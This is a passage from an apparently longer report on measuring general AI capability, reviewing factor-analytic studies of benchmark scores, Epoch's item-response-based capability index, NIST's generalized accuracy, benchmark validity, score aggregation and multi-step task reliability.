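Suppose that tests of coding, mathematics and law have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single common factor. Coding then correlates with mathematics at 0.72 and with law at 0.63, and mathematics correlates with law at 0.56. An analyst who has only these correlations can work back to the loadings. Multiplying coding's two correlations and dividing by the third gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is both the square of coding's loading and the share of the variance in coding scores that the factor explains. The share is 64%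 for mathematics and 49% for law, so the factor explains about 65% of the variance overall.

Three tests give three correlations, which are just enough to determine three loadings, so this example can't test whether there is a single factor. Four tests give six correlations but have only four loadings, so a single-factor model can fail to fit. If it does, the analyst adds more factors.

Principal component analysis is a close relative that makes no claim about hidden causes. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, this first component explains a share of

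(1 + (k − 1) r) / k

of the variance. For five tests, that is 76% if r is 0.7, but it is already 20% if the tests have nothing in common. Chance raises the figure further when there are few models, so careful analysts shuffle the scores within each test and repeat the calculation to see what chance alone produces.

### What the studies found

The early studies covered models that are now far behind the frontier. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in results from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text), and concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". They acknowledged that the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. The factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51,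 so a more general factor could underlie them.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed many more language models, taken from a public leaderboard. All the tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They had expected four distinct abilities beneath a general one, but that statistical model produced negative variances, which are impossible. After exploring the data, they settled on a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. They had also dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of the same test, the kind of selection Michell complained of in psychology. The general factor is probably too strong to be an artefact of these choices, but the exact structure needs confirming on fresh data.

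Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The next two gave more weight to mathematics and programming.

Later studies mostly found the same result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor on which all ten of its benchmarks loaded heavily. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the model-benchmark pairs, and found that two factors were enough. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found a dominant factor but argued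 that it is weakening.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors (33%, 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first component, about 97% by three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
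| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, one complete part of their table | 11 | 7 | 78% by the first component, 91% by two |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the methods and the numbers of tests differ. Some also rest on very little data. Another complete part of the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and two components explain 96% of its variance. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six models can differ from one another in at most five independent directions. Their stronger evidence is that they predicted missing scores best with two factors.

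Krakauer's evidence of decline has the same weakness. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories beginning to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length. However, when scores for seven models on five tests are shuffled, the first component still explains more than 58% of the variance about one time in twenty, so samples of this size are weak evidence of a trend. Krakauer also reports that no second factor passed the test against shuffled data.

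### Joining tests that few models have taken

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test. AI models seldom do, because developers stop running old benchmarks once models get nearly everything right, and older models would score close to zero on new ones. Item response theory, which CAISI uses for its combined score, can connect models that never took the same test. CAISI's formula has only a capability and a difficulty. A common extension adds a slope a:

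P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ the model's ability and b the question's difficulty. When θ equals b, the model succeeds half the time. The slope determines how fast P changes around that point. A question with a steeper slope better separates models just above its difficulty from those just below it, but it distinguishes models over a narrower range of ability.

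In an invented example, an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model M scores 73% on the easy test, which puts its ability at 1. It scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must also be 1. Model N has taken only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts its ability at 2, one unit above the test's difficulty. The formula predicts that N would score 88% on the easy test. With real data, software adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible.

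The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The dataset contains 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excludes models with three scores or fewer. A chain of models connects WinoGrande, an old test of everyday language understanding, to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although few models have informative scores on both.

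Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to scores for whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As they point out, a benchmark therefore counts about twice as much if someone splits it into two similar halves and enters each separately, although the questions and answers are the same. The weights in the index thus depend partly on how benchmark makers grouped their questions. The method also probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them and such scores give little information about where the middle of the curve lies.

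### The zero and the unit

Different sets of fitted numbers can give the same predictions. The formula gives P = 0.73 with θ = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, and also with θ = 102, b = 100 and a = 0.5. Doubling every ability and difficulty, then adding 100 to each, and halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine where zero is or how large a unit is, so someone has to choose both.

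Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says it may revisit these reference points. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which adapts the index to computer science research, puts Kimi K2.7 at 0 and sets the scale so that a gain of ten points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

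If one model scores 174 on Epoch's index and another scores 169, the five points between them are a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. That ratio would be the same whatever zero and unit the index used. As with CAISI's score, the gap does not mean that the first model is 3% more capable, because that percentage depends on where the zero is set.

Even this comparison depends on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, about the same as the S-shaped curve (86.4%). One could even stretch the upper part of the ability scale, bend every curve to match, and get exactly the same predictions. The scores support the order of the models much better than the distances between them, which is close to what Michell said about people.

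Anchoring the scale to something outside it would make the numbers easier to interpret. The evaluation organisation METR uses human working time as its anchor. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch's index has no such anchor, which lets it combine many more benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret.

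### The dimension that Epoch called Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what Epoch's single-number index leaves out. It used the data behind the index, kept only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score using the five most similar neighbours in the data. The first principal component explained about half the variance, noticeably less than in most of the earlier studies. Its weights were all positive and fairly even.

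The second component was only borderline significant. Models with high values were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is how the component got its name. The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, and included GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The component thus reflects a developer's priorities more than how advanced a model is.

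The single-number model's errors follow a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues found that it underestimated the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and overestimated that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its field.

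Adding people to the sample makes a single scale harder to defend. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* extends the index to human baselines and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. No single difficulty value b can describe such a benchmark for both groups, so the paper fits a version with four skill axes. Epoch's scale therefore measures how difficult a task is for recent language models.

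### Two accuracies from the same answers

The index takes each benchmark score as given, but a score can be an estimate of more than one quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

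Suppose that a model answers 200 questions ten times each, and gets 160 of them right every time and 40 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, and the runs give no sign of any uncertainty. For generalized accuracy, the 200 questions are only a sample, and the standard uncertainty is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

This gives a 95% interval from about 74% to 86%. The model and its answers are the same in both cases, but the evaluator has chosen a different measurand, which has a different uncertainty. Adding new questions would narrow the wider interval, but running the same questions again would not.

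The right measurand depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A developer who wants to check that an update has not broken anything can use benchmark accuracy. A university that wants a model to answer its students' science questions needs generalized accuracy, because the students will ask questions that are not in the benchmark. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A headline that one model has overtaken the other may therefore be supported only for benchmark accuracy.

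To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models. In a simple form, such a model looks like item response theory:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

with the difficulties b treated as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, such as the ability of each AI model under test, with random ones, such as the difficulty of a question. Averaging P over the whole distribution of difficulties gives the generalized accuracy. The method requires more assumptions than a plain average, and in return gives narrower intervals if the assumptions hold.

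They fitted these models to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were harder for the language models than the physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to how hard the questions were for the language models.

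A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their errors followed different patterns. One task is solving word problems about small tables, and the other is judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently across attempts, but some table questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, the questions varied less in difficulty, and the models more often changed their answer to the same question. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters to someone who can ask several times and take the majority answer.

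"Questions similar to those in the benchmark" is still a loose description of a population. As with GLUE's tasks, nobody drew GPQA-Diamond's questions at random from a complete list. The wider interval accounts for the uncertainty from using these 200 questions rather than 200 others of the same kind, but not for the possibility that students ask a different kind.

The same choice arises with benchmarks, which are themselves a sample of the tests that people could have written. Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks and refitted their index 100 times. The best models improved by a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore holds when the selection changes, though its size varies a fair amount. But every refit drew on the same 38 benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues think lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning.

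### Why correlated scores need not mean one ability

The correlations between test scores depend heavily on which models a researcher includes. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of the same age, with a standard deviation of 10 points each, but developers improve both over the years, which adds a shared standard deviation of 20 points. Across all the models, the skills then correlate at 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. A researcher who compared only this month's models would find no correlation. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* similarly warns that benchmarks with sparse data from a wide range of dates will show higher correlations.

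To test how much of the general factor comes from progress over time, Krakauer removed each benchmark's linear trend over release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations among the five benchmarks remained positive. Progress over time therefore accounts for some of the general factor, but not all of it.

The number of independent models is also smaller than the total number tested. The leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac used had 3,862 entries, many of them fine-tuned or merged versions of other models. They cut the list to 591, partly by removing models with similar names, but models with different names can still share most of their training.

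A strong general factor could also reflect what benchmark makers choose to test. Nine of the 12 tests in that study came from MMLU, one large multiple-choice exam, and none of the 12 tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated their general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75% as a sign that current benchmarks mostly measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic cognitive abilities. In Krakauer's data, a coding test and a hard knowledge test correlated at only 0.04, although few models had scores on both.

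Even a general factor that appears in every sample may not be an ability, because larger models and longer training raise many scores together. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Ruan and colleagues could predict the first component almost perfectly from the logarithm of training compute within most families of models built to the same recipe. Training compute is a well-defined quantity, but it is not the same as capability, since two models with equal compute can differ a great deal in what they can do.

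Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

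Changing one thing about a model and measuring the effect on its scores is more informative than correlations alone. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions had higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) but lower language-modelling scores (−0.50), which could not happen if both scores reflected a single quantity. This is only a hint, because there were just 29 models and they differed in many other ways, but any laboratory that trains models could run a controlled version of the comparison.

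Other structures can produce the same correlations. Krakauer mentions several from the long dispute over human intelligence, including Godfrey Thomson's 1916 proposal that each test draws on many small, independent skills. If there were 100 such skills and each test used a random 73 of them with equal weight, any two tests would share about 53 skills. Their scores would then correlate at about 53/73, or 0.73, which matches the average that Ilić and Gignac found. Factor analysis would yield a general factor that explains about 73% of the variance, although the example contains no general ability.

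In another account, called mutualism, abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop. A language model that reads better might learn more mathematics from its training text. Alternatively, many tests may rely on the same few processes, so that a weakness in one process lowers scores on all of them. Factor analysis alone can't distinguish these structures from a single common cause.

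In Thomson's example, the share of the 100 skills that a model has is still a sensible general measure, and an average over many tests would estimate it well. But this share is a total over separate skills, so it depends on which skills are on the list. Adding 50 skills for handling images could change each model's share and the ranking of models. To report such a total, evaluators still need a task distribution, which earlier definitions of general capability lacked.

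### How well a few scores predict the rest

Supporters of a general measure can reply that its cause matters less than whether it predicts anything. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, or 3.9 with five well-chosen benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and the coding contest site Codeforces. For comparison, they note that repeated runs of the same test can differ by one to three points and different testing software can shift a score by more than five.

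Predicting models that did not yet exist is a harder test, because the researcher cannot adjust the method to fit them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, each from data that predated its release plus five of its own scores. The median error was 4.8 points. Ruan and colleagues had earlier predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only simpler benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5.

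These are good results, but half the predictions were off by more than 4.8 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used two factors in addition to averages for each model and each benchmark, so their success supports summarizing a model with a short profile at least as much as with a single number. They do not claim that the other benchmarks are unnecessary, since running a test can reveal particular failures or show that a model has seen the questions before.

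Epoch's single-number index predicts less precisely, with a typical error of about 10 points on the fitted scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variance on average. Ho and colleagues also compared the index with METR's time horizons, which were not among its inputs. A linear fit between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85 (where 1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.75 for GPQA-Diamond alone. FrontierMath alone had an R² of 0.97, but on only about ten models.

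*Messier* (2026) comes closer to Regnault's method of checking one instrument against another. It fitted a simple item response model to its own collection of task-level results, which had a different mix of benchmarks, and compared the resulting ranking of 74 models with Epoch's. The two rankings largely agreed, which is useful evidence that the order does not depend on one organisation's choices. However, developers may have trained for many of the benchmarks in both collections.

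Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training. They sorted recent benchmarks by whether any major developer had published a score on them, and fitted the index to each group separately. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. Yearly progress is about 0.55 units, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large as 0.12. So the general pattern doesn't seem to come only from the tests that developers report. But the other benchmarks are also public tests of familiar skills such as coding, writing and games, and developers may have trained for those skills without reporting the scores.

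Epoch suggests a stricter test, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, and see whether its scores follow the general dimension. It is hard for outsiders to tell what counts as unusual, because they do not know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, so the unusual tests that people hear about may not be representative.

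## What is lost when capability is split into narrow tests

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but nobody has shown that a single ability explains this. An institute can avoid the question by testing many skills separately and not combining the results, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation. However, a long list of narrow scores may leave out something people need to know about a general-purpose model.

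### The case for narrow tests

Suppose a travel company wants a model to answer customers' emails. The model has to understand the complaint, find the booking, calculate the refund and write a polite reply. A tester could give the whole task a single score, say 85%, or test the four skills separately.

Separate tests make each measurand easier to define. The company's accountants know what a correct refund is, so they can write that test and take responsibility for it. If the model gets 352 of 400 refunds right, its accuracy is 88%, with a standard uncertainty of about 1.6 percentage points. The company can then leave refunds to ordinary software and use the model for the rest, an option it would not have seen from the single score of 85%. A company that never pays refunds can ignore that test.

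Splitting also helps when a score mixes several skills. GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, requires reading, reasoning and arithmetic, and a model that fails may be weak at any of them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) suggests rating how much reading and reasoning each problem needs. It also suggests accepting an answer such as 3 × 12 + 5 and calculating the result with software, so that arithmetic errors don't affect the score. In general, it advises benchmark makers to measure the parts of an ability separately, although it accepts that combining several measures can help when no single one is adequate.

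### Many of the parts are weak

The case for splitting assumes that the narrow tests are good. To find out how good they are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out papers that did not fit, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522. They kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

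| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The authors define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The authors give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Random sampling supplies at least some of the items | 17.1% |
| The authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| The items include complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concern something whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, to show what unrepresentative items can hide. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

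They make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. Explain the limits of any data taken from older benchmarks or exams.
5. Check whether models have seen the items in training, and hold some items back.
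6. Report uncertainty and compare models with statistical methods.
7. Study the errors that models make.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of something that matters.

By these standards, they consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, though leaked questions have probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful that it is a valid test of logical reasoning.

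The percentages are approximate because reviewers didn't always agree. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. It doesn't show how inaccurate the scores are, since a benchmark with no written definition may still rank models correctly.

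Even well-made narrow tests need a stated connection to the general capability they are meant to measure. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) examined SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE intended to measure general language understanding. One of its eight datasets tests causal reasoning, but SuperGLUE's creators did not define causal reasoning or explain how it contributes to understanding language. HELM, which was intended to measure practical utility, did better because its creators named seven qualities they thought a useful system should have, including accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its success rate).

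### How the averaging rule picks the winner

Someone who has many narrow scores will often want to combine them. Suppose two models take three tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 62 |
| Model Q | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

P has the higher arithmetic mean (the sum of the three scores divided by three), but Q has the higher geometric mean (the cube root of their product).

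Each rule suits a different use. If a customer has equal numbers of three separate kinds of task, P will complete 70% of them and Q 68%. But if every job needs all three skills, and failures are independent, P will complete 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 24% and Q will complete 0.68³ = 31%. The geometric mean always ranks models in the same order as this product. Choosing an average therefore involves an assumption about how people's work combines the skills. Liu and colleagues found that benchmark creators seldom justify their rule in this way. When they give a reason, it is usually that the rule is standard or that earlier researchers used it.

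The ranking depends on the weights as well as the rule. With the arithmetic mean, P leads as long as Test 3 has less than about 37% of the weight. Equal weighting gives that test 33%, so a small increase would reverse the ranking.

A test also counts for more if its scores are more spread out, even when all the weights are equal. In another invented example, model A scores 90% on a set of yes-or-no questions and 60% on a coding test, while model B scores 70% and 75%. A leads on average, 75 to 72.5. Suppose someone then replaces half of the yes-or-no answer key with random answers. A's expected score on that test falls to 70% and B's to 60%, because each gets half of those questions right by chance. A is still better at the yes-or-no questions, but B now leads overall, 67.5 to 65.

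Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied this effect in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others, including HELM, use only the rankings and order models by how often they beat one another. Ranking models this way avoids the problem of unequal spreads but has a different weakness. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, three models take nine tests, and then a fourth model, D, joins.

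| Number of tests | Ranking of A, B and C | Ranking after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B tie with ten pairwise wins each. Adding D does not change how A, B and C rank against one another on any test. But B beats D on all nine tests, while A beats D on only six, so B moves ahead of A.

Other ways to combine rankings have faults too. Zhang and Hardt adapted a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections in the 1950s. A method that combines only rankings, and that works for every possible set of rankings of three or more models, cannot meet all of these conditions:

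- No single test decides the result regardless of the others.
- If one model beats another on every test, it also ranks higher overall.
- Adding or removing a model never changes the order of two others.

The theorem does not show how often problems arise in real benchmarks, so Zhang and Hardt measured this. They defined diversity as how much tests disagree about the ranking, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for random rankings. They defined sensitivity as the largest change they could produce in the overall ranking by making changes that should not matter. They introduced random answers in benchmarks that average scores and added extra models to those that use rankings.

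Across seven benchmarks that average scores, diversity and sensitivity correlated at 0.96. GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst random answers found reversed the order of 11% of all pairs of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of pairs reversed. Across eleven benchmarks that use rankings, the correlation was 0.61. The software package *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024) can run these checks on a new benchmark.

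These are worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive pattern of random answers and allowed it to replace 99% or more of a test's answer key. When they kept at least half of each key, only 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed places. Random answers add the same expected amount to every model's score, so they affect the ranking exactly as a smaller weight for that test would. The result can therefore be read as showing that the weights decide the ranking when tests disagree and matter little when they agree.

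How well tests agree depends partly on how finely one divides them. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed the results of 16 AI systems on thousands of tasks for agents. One component explained 67.1% of the variance in scores for whole benchmarks but only 32.0% for single tasks. Some of this drop is expected, because a benchmark score averages out the luck in individual tasks. But benchmarks do not always correspond to distinct skills. For 17 of 54 benchmarks, tasks from other benchmarks predicted the results better than tasks from the same benchmark. An evaluator who treats each benchmark as a separate skill may therefore count one skill several times and miss differences within another.

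### Ten steps in a row

Average test scores don't measure how often a model can finish a job that needs several skills one after another. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a model passes each step 95% of the time. If failures are independent and any failure ruins the job, the model completes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its jobs. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | Share of jobs completed |
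|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 60% |
| The model notices and corrects half of its errors | 78% |
| Half the jobs are easy (99% per step) and half are hard (91% per step) | 65% |
| All failures fall on the same 5% of jobs | 95% |
| No job has more than one failure | 50% |
| Success falls by one percentage point with each step, from 95% to 86% | 37% |

If a model succeeds at each step of a ten-step job 95% of the time, as it does when the steps are tested separately, and can't correct its errors, it will complete between 50% and 95% of jobs. More trials of the separate steps can't narrow this range, because the completion rate depends on how often failures at different steps occur in the same job, and only a test that includes several steps can measure that. Separate tests also can't show whether steps get harder within a job, for example because the model has to work from its own slightly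 faulty notes.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 frontier models, with five runs of each task, and reports that the pattern of failures varies between models. Of two models with the same accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different tasks each time. A company can route the tasks the first model fails to people, but it can't do this for the second model because it doesn't know in advance which tasks will fail.

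The researchers also found that most agents could not tell which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. It is therefore risky to assume that a model will notice half of its errors. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks.

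A low score on a combined task does not prove that a model is bad at combining skills. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets 98% of single additions right would pass about 82% of such exercises if its errors were independent. The exercise is harder than a single addition, but it needs no more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of bundling amalgamation, and say that benchmark makers often use it to make items harder.

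A fair experiment would compare a model's result on a whole job with the result predicted from its scores on the separate steps. Testers could measure each step alone, then within the job, and then within the job with correct results supplied for all earlier steps. If the model does well only when given correct earlier results, its own mistakes are carrying over. If it does worse than on the separate tests even with those correct results, the longer job is causing difficulty. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* makes a similar comparison for tasks with images.

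Evaluators can't test every combination of skills. Twenty skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which the skills are used. Evaluators have to choose the combinations that matter, which requires knowing what people will use the model for.

### Uses that nobody listed

A set of narrow tests covers only the uses that somebody thought of. This may not matter to an organisation with one known use, since it can build its own assessment, as NIST proposes with the TEVV-Athlon. It matters more to a government that wants to know what a new model will make possible. Even many test results may show nothing about an untested use, unless they reflect something that carries over to it.

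The choice of tests is also uneven. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching, in which software checks whether an answer is identical to the expected one, for at least part of the scoring. Only 13.0% used any human ratings, and 17.1% used a language model as a judge. Exact matching can check the travel company's refunds but not the tact of its replies, so if the company relies only on exact matching, it may have four excellent tests of bookings and refunds and none of how the model treats an angry customer.

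The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether automated grading suits their objective, and to treat automated tests as a complement to other methods. Narrow tasks are often easier to grade automatically than open-ended work such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so evaluators who rely on narrow tests are especially at risk of choosing them for convenience. Evaluators can also choose a whole job because it is easy to grade.

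### Predicting results from general demands

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that splitting capability can work. They described every question by how much it demands of a set of general abilities, instead of treating each benchmark as a skill. They then used those demands to predict whether a model would answer correctly.

Eighteen scales measure what a question demands, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A further number describes how hard the answer is to guess. A logic puzzle might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

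GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then worked towards a consensus. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and gave each an ability level on every scale. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions where no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its estimated ability at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models were tested,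 unlike the results of factor analysis and item response theory.

The scales help to explain results that look contradictory. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) compare a DeepSeek model's scores on four benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning: 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. The two parts of OlymMATH differ mainly in how much reasoning they demand. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH, but it also requires a good deal of scientific knowledge, which is why the model did no better on it.

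The scales can also be used to check the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues required a benchmark to include a wide range of demands on the abilities its makers say it measures, and low demands on all others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. For instance, one set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but the questions varied most in how much knowledge of the applied and social sciences they required. The cut-offs for "wide" and "low" are conventions, and stricter or looser ones would change some verdicts. According to the ratings, most of the benchmarks also made no demands on spatial reasoning or on understanding other minds.

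Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model to predict the probability of a correct answer from a question's ratings. They compared this method with a Llama model trained to predict success from the text of the question, and with a simpler method based on the words in the question. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a question the language model got right above one it got wrong, averaged over the 15 language models with more weight on the more accurate ones. Guessing would give 0.50.

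| Method | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from new tasks | Questions from new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Words in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On average, the probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. A plain average score can't distinguish between questions, because it gives each one the same chance of success. Zhou and colleagues also found that their scales predicted results better than a division by subject did. So it matters how one splits capability, and splitting it by general demands preserves information that carries over to new tests.

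This is strong evidence that narrow results provide some information about other tasks. It also bears on combinations of skills, since most of the questions make several demands at once. However, the predictions come from the statistical models, which were trained on thousands of each language model's answers. The 18 ability levels summarize those answers, and the accuracy figures do not show how well someone could predict results from the levels alone.

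The predictions also do not show that the scales measure quantities in Michell's sense. Zhou and colleagues describe them as ratio scales, but their statistical model, a random forest, sorts questions by whether a rating is above or below certain thresholds, so it would work equally well if the levels conveyed only order.

Accuracy fell most for the models that reason at length before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the probability in the table fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this happened mainly because the questions do not cover all combinations of demands and too few are hard enough to challenge the best models. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so the problem would be worse for them, and the scales would need new levels at the top.

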